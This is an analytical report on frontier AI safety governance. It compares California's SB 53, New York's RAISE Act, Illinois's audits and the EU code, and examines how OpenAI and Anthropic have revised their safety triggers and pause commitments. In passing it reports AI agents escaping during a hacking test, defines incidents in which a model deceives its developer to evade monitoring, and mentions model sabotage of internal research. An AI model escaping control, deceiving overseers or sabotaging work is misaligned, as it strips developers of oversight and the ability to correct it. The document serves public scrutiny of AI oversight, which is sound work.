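California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which train models with very large amounts of computation and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year, and the department may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

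SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's own rule is stricter, since it requires changes to be public by the day they take effect, but Anthropic could drop that rule, while the 30-day deadline is a legal requirement for the companies SB 53 covers.

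The framework must also describe how the developer will revisit it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". California thus requires companies to disclose their update triggers but prescribes none beyond the annual review, and the word "any" seems to allow a company to have none of its own. The developer also decides how much it can modify a model before it must publish a new transparency report, as long as the framework explains how it decides.

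Developers also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The default is every three months, but a developer can propose another reasonable schedule in writing.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition, set out in a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, is fairly narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

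The agents' first escapes at OpenAI in May and June probably would not have met this definition, because they hurt nobody and happened during a hacking test. Anthropic's missing filters don't fit it easily either. Even when an incident qualifies, SB 53 requires the company to report it but not to review its framework. The company could file the report on time and leave the rules that failed unchanged until the next annual review.

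### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and review them each year, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. OpenAI connected its tests to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, 2026. If both laws had been in force and had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 23 under New York's law and by August 4 under California's. Neither deadline would have helped with the warnings in May and June, because nobody at OpenAI had yet recognised them as part of a serious incident.

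| Rules | What forces a review of the framework | Who enforces them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | 12 months, or earlier doubts about adequacy or adherence | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | One year | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
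| New York's RAISE Act | One year | The state attorney general, alongside a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European fines are for breaking the AI Act, since the code is only a way to show compliance with it. They are also far larger than California's. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million in Europe. In California, it would face a maximum of $1 million per violation, the same as a company with €500 million in turnover. If delaying a release by a month costs a developer more than $1 million, the Californian fine alone gives it little reason to wait, though the risk of a public lawsuit over safety might give it more.

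Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, whereas the California and New York laws depend heavily on what a company discovers and reports about itself. An auditor can look for lapses the company missed, provided the auditor has access to the systems as well as the paperwork. Annual audits are still too far apart to replace frequent automatic checks of the safeguards.

### From a promise to a legal duty

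A company that broke a voluntary framework risked criticism and perhaps losing some employees. Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own published framework. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report them internally. Enforcement depends on these protections because employees are often the only people who know that a test was late or a safeguard was missing.

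Anthropic, which endorsed the law, argued in December 2025 that it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to starting a review within ten days could break the law by missing that deadline, but a violation of a commitment to review "as appropriate" would be nearly impossible to prove. The European code limits this problem by specifying what a framework must contain, such as measurable tiers and an assessment of adherence. California mostly enforces what the company wrote, so a vague framework is safer for the company there than a precise one.

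### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent dispute of this kind began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by launching the model without safeguards that its framework requires before wide internal use. Those safeguards are meant to protect against misbehaviour by the model itself.

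OpenAI denied this. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to pursue a goal independently over a long period. It had tested the model for this autonomy and concluded that the model didn't have it.

The critics' reading fits the text better, because the requirement refers to High cyber ability and wide internal use and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, for which its framework sets no threshold, so an outsider couldn't tell how much autonomy would trigger them. There is still some sense in OpenAI's reading, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer opportunities to do damage without human direction.

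OpenAI's habit of designating models as a precaution makes the question even harder. The framework's duties apply to models that reach a threshold, but OpenAI said only that it was treating this model as if it had reached one. A company could argue that precautionary safeguards are voluntary and that it may choose which to apply. If regulators accepted that argument, the "cannot rule out" trigger would be much weaker than it appears.

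OpenAI could have avoided most of this by amending the sentence before the launch. SB 53 would have required it only to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the framework had been voluntary, OpenAI's explanation of what it meant would probably have ended the matter. Under SB 53, the attorney general can disagree with that explanation and ask a court to decide.

### Two frameworks at one company

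Anthropic has separated its legal duties from its voluntary commitments. On December 19, 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail such plans. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go beyond the law or differ from it.

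Anthropic says it wants the scaling policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, without expanding to cover every legal obligation. The scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while the compliance documents use the statutory definitions.

The compliance framework is broader than the scaling policy in some respects. It covers hacking as well as radiological and nuclear threats, all of which GovAI found missing from version 3.0 of the policy. It also has tiers for evaluating capabilities and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

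Critics are more concerned about models that Anthropic uses internally. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separate framework in a reply to Calvin. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the exchange, summarises Amodei's defence as a need for flexibility. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

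Keeping voluntary commitments separate from legal ones lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it falls short. If every goal were enforceable, it would probably publish fewer of them. Work done for the voluntary document can also help with legal compliance. GovAI thinks the information in Anthropic's risk reports is broadly consistent with what California and the European code expect companies to provide.

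But the split makes it easy to misjudge which promises are binding. The scaling policy contains Anthropic's rule that it must analyse a significantly riskier internal model within 30 days, and the threshold for AI research that Anthropic declared met in November. If Anthropic missed the 30-day deadline, California could penalise it for that only if the compliance framework contained the same promise. The state could still act if Anthropic made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, whichever document it appeared in.

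The same difficulty affects any comparison of published policies with the law. METR warns that a gap between the two may not mean a company is breaking the rules, because the company may keep separate compliance documents. For example, Meta's published framework has no review interval, but if Meta is a large frontier developer under SB 53, it must review the framework every year anyway.

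## When companies loosen their own triggers

A developer can avoid a burdensome trigger without breaking its framework by changing the framework first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their frameworks since April 2025. Some of the changes reduced the safeguards the company had promised, and others raised the level of danger at which a promise applied. Both companies gave reasons, several of them good. But a company often learns that a trigger is badly written only when a model gets close to it, which is also when the company has the most to gain from loosening it.

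### OpenAI's rival-release clause

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safeguard requirements. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It presented this as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and attached four conditions. OpenAI must:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed;
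- acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The exception has some logic, because OpenAI's filters prevent less harm if attackers can already get the same help from an unfiltered rival. But the third condition compares OpenAI's change with a world that the rival has already made more dangerous. Suppose the rival's release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add another 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI might not consider that a meaningful increase. If ten companies reasoned this way and each added the same amount, they would together add one percentage point.

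The fourth condition sets a minimum, but a very low one if the rival has almost no safeguards. Public acknowledgement is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, and OpenAI promised it before any adjustment. OpenAI's main decisions in 2026, on Astra and after the Hugging Face breach, added safeguards rather than loosening them.

The same update removed persuasion from the framework, so a model's persuasive ability alone can no longer trigger safeguards under it. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

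### Anthropic's security standard, May 2025

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, and launched Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard later that month. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning employees whom a capable foreign government had recruited or coerced. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic could meet the standard without showing that it could stop a technically skilled employee from stealing a model's weights.

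Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers the standard covered. For biological and chemical weapons, it worried about many people using a model without filters, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights. For AI research, its main concern was a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

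These arguments about which attack is most likely are reasonable, but a single thief could publish the weights, which would do more lasting damage than a jailbreak that Anthropic can fix. Anthropic also cited no evidence newer than its previous revision on March 31, so its explanation doesn't account for why the change came just before the standard took effect. In its public log, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote.

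The 2026 policy, Version 3.0, addresses insiders again. It recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, developers protect against malicious employees who have "maximal levels of access". Anthropic's own plans for that stage include monitoring insiders for suspicious behaviour, but do not guarantee that the company could stop them.

### Version 3.0 drops the commitment to pause

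In its 2025 policy, Anthropic described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed this language in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It also moved the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

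The old commitment always had an exception. GovAI traces it to 2023, when Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 edition made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

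Before Version 3.0, Anthropic promised strong safeguards that it might weaken if rivals didn't match them. It now promises weaker safeguards that it will strengthen in certain situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
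| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, with delays if needed |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A highly capable model is one that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI itself. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Oddly, under the first commitment, Anthropic can also end the delay if a competitor catches up, even though its own safeguards are no closer to being ready.

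The biggest practical change is to security. Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. GovAI notes that the equivalent standard, the research organisation RAND's Security Level 4, now appears only among the industry recommendations. So when Anthropic declared in November 2026 that its AI research threshold had been met, it had not unconditionally promised to reach that standard before continuing. The old threshold measured acceleration differently, so it might not have been met.

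Version 3.0 also removed a lower threshold for AI research and the obligation that came with it. For a model past that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks, which partly made up for the removal.

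### How version 3 works

The new policy lists both recommendations for the industry and the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, including keeping its ASL-3 safeguards. For the higher levels of danger, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but it doesn't list every safeguard they would need.

Anthropic sets out its more ambitious plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them.

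One of Anthropic's goals was for its internal search for jailbreaks to match or beat its bug-bounty programmes. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 1, 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological filters from April to September.

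By April 2, Anthropic had met other, easier goals by launching its planned "moonshot" security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Starting a project is much easier than achieving the security it is meant to provide, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

The risk reports, due every three to six months, cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also say where its practices have departed from the previous report. If it concludes that the risk is high, it can still go ahead, as long as it explains why.

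Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. The reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but can't block a model. Under version 3.2, in effect from April 29, 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

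GovAI values the reports and the roadmap, especially the information about internal models, but notes that they rely largely on Anthropic's own account. The company sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. GovAI thinks Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

### A higher bar for novel weapons

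Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons twice in 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, summarises the second revision in its *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

| Edition | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Version 2.2, May 2025 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for example by designing novel weapons |
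| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, obtain and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
| Version 3.3, May 2026 | Functionally replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish |

The February revision tightened the threshold by covering attackers other than states, but loosened it by requiring a much larger potential catastrophe and leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also weakened what it would do if a model reached the threshold. It had expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, but in version 3.0 it promised protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, along with recommendations to policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

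The May revision loosened the threshold, judging by ConductAtlas's summary. A model could help an expert team significantly by solving a few of its hardest problems without being able to replace a leading specialist throughout the project. That model could meet the February threshold but not the May one. The reverse is hard to imagine, because a model that could replace the specialist would almost certainly help the team significantly.

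Anthropic calls the May revision a clarification and says in its policy log that the purpose was "to better track the threat model of concern". It may have a point. Almost any good scientific model gives an expert team some useful help, so the old wording could have led to repeated arguments about what counted as significant. But fewer models can reach the new threshold, so it is looser as well as clearer, and Anthropic should have said so.

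### The argument for letting companies revise

Early thresholds have proved hard to measure. Anthropic says the science of evaluation cannot yet give "dispositive answers" about whether a model has passed one. Some thresholds were too strict, such as the replication threshold that Anthropic dropped in 2024.

Strict consequences can also distort the measurements. If a company must stop training once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a strong reason to find that the model hasn't. GovAI reports this as one of the justifications for version 3.0. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold when doing so no longer required it to pause. That fits this argument, though nobody can know what the company would have announced under the old rules.

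Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. According to GovAI, he thinks "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely" and that the highest security levels aren't currently possible. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

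Anthropic's broader argument is that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says a careful company would also lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

A pause by a careful company reduces the total risk only if the risk from its own models is greater than the risk the pause adds from its rivals. For example, if the company contributes 2 points of risk and its rivals 10, the total is 12. A pause that raises the rivals' risk to 11 lowers the total to 11, but one that raises the rivals' risk to 13 increases the total to 13.

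Nobody has measured d, and a company that wants to keep training has a reason to estimate it in its own favor. The answer also depends on how long the pause lasts. A pause of a few weeks might barely change what rivals do, while a two-year pause could put them far ahead.

### The argument that a promise should cost something

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic shouldn't pause merely because it once said it would. He thinks it was better to announce the change in advance than to break the policy quietly later. But he argues that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on, and that doing so makes future agreements between companies and governments harder.

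Mowshowitz objects partly to how Anthropic presented the original commitment. He argues that a company whose promise depends on its rivals should say so prominently from the start. Anthropic had an escape clause, but he says it read like a provision for emergencies. Under version 3.0, Anthropic is willing to reach the dangerous thresholds first, even when its models add more than a small amount of risk. He concludes that Anthropic now offers "only statements of intent" and that outsiders must decide whether to trust its leaders.

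Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" given Anthropic's aims and agrees that the company was right to abandon it. He still wants people to hold Anthropic accountable for making the promise.

GovAI is more sympathetic. It first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but came to prefer an honest revision to a commitment that Anthropic wouldn't follow. It had already doubted that the company would pause. It still criticises Anthropic for letting people believe the commitment was firmer than it was, and worries that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

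A trigger matters most when it requires something a company would prefer not to do. If the company can rewrite the trigger at that moment, outsiders can't rely on it, even if each revision is sensible. A regulator might reasonably hold off on a strict rule because a company has promised to stop at a threshold. If the company later drops that promise, the regulator has lost the years when it could have prepared the rule.

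### Pauses without a fixed threshold

Companies slowed down several times in 2026 even though no fixed capability threshold required them to. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their security incidents, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

In November, Anthropic went further and delayed pre-training of its next frontier model, planned for that month, until January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was at least six weeks and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training.

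These decisions suggest that a company can slow down without a binding promise and despite competition. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay, which Amodei called substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

But all of these pauses were short or limited in scope, and the companies chose when to end them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, which is a much stricter condition than one required safeguard not being ready.

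The delay is also small compared with the rough doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic. If all progress stopped for six weeks and continued at twice the old pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, Anthropic would still make as much progress that year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace.

In an exchange with Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei also listed earlier costly choices by Anthropic: a delay to Claude Mythos, aggressive biology filters and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

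The critics' strongest claim, that a movable threshold binds no one, is also too broad. Anthropic introduced its biology safeguards in 2025 and kept them in version 3.0. It says the policy pushed it to develop better filters than it otherwise would have. However, it could implement ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, and it dropped its promise of stronger safeguards when it judged it couldn't deliver them alone. The triggers seem to have worked when compliance was expensive but manageable, and failed when compliance might have required a long pause.

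### How to keep revisions honest

Companies need to be able to correct bad thresholds, so banning revisions would be a mistake. Four checks would make it harder to weaken a threshold for convenience, though companies and lawmakers have adopted only parts of them.

| Check | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change | Anthropic publishes a new version by the day it takes effect, and California allows 30 days afterwards | Time for outsiders to object before the change |
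| A published comparison of versions | Anthropic has posted marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.3, and the European code requires a changelog with reasons | Anthropic's version list links no marked-up comparison for 3.0, the largest rewrite |
| Outside approval for weakening | Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust has no veto over changes to the policy |
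| No weakening while a model is under assessment | No such rule in Anthropic's policy, California's law or the European code | A rule that the old threshold still applies to that model |

A 60-day notice requirement should apply only to changes that weaken a trigger, since nobody benefits from waiting two months for a stronger filter. It would have let outsiders question Anthropic's narrower security standard before Claude Opus 4 launched. A company might need an exception for emergencies, but it could publish its reasons and let the exception expire unless an outside body approved it.

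Outside approval would be the strongest check, because it would take the final decision away from the people who want to release the model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could provide this check at Anthropic if the policy required its approval for any weakening. Its role in choosing reviewers is a step in that direction. Amodei's proposals for legislation would go further. Mathur reports that they would let regulators block a release, or even internal training, if the regulators found the risks unacceptable. A company that loosened its own threshold would then still have to meet the regulator's.

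Companies could apply a weaker threshold only to models whose training begins after the threshold is published. Under that rule, the May 2025 security change could not have applied to Claude Opus 4. This would be simpler than a complete freeze on threshold changes during assessments, which wouldn't work well because large developers almost always have some model under test.

These checks all require someone to decide whether a revision weakens the policy, and companies will often describe a looser threshold as a clarification. A company could address this by assessing each new model under both the old and new wording for a year and publishing both results. If Anthropic did this for novel weapons, readers could see whether any model had met the February threshold but not the May one. If none had, it would be much easier to believe that the company had only clarified its meaning.
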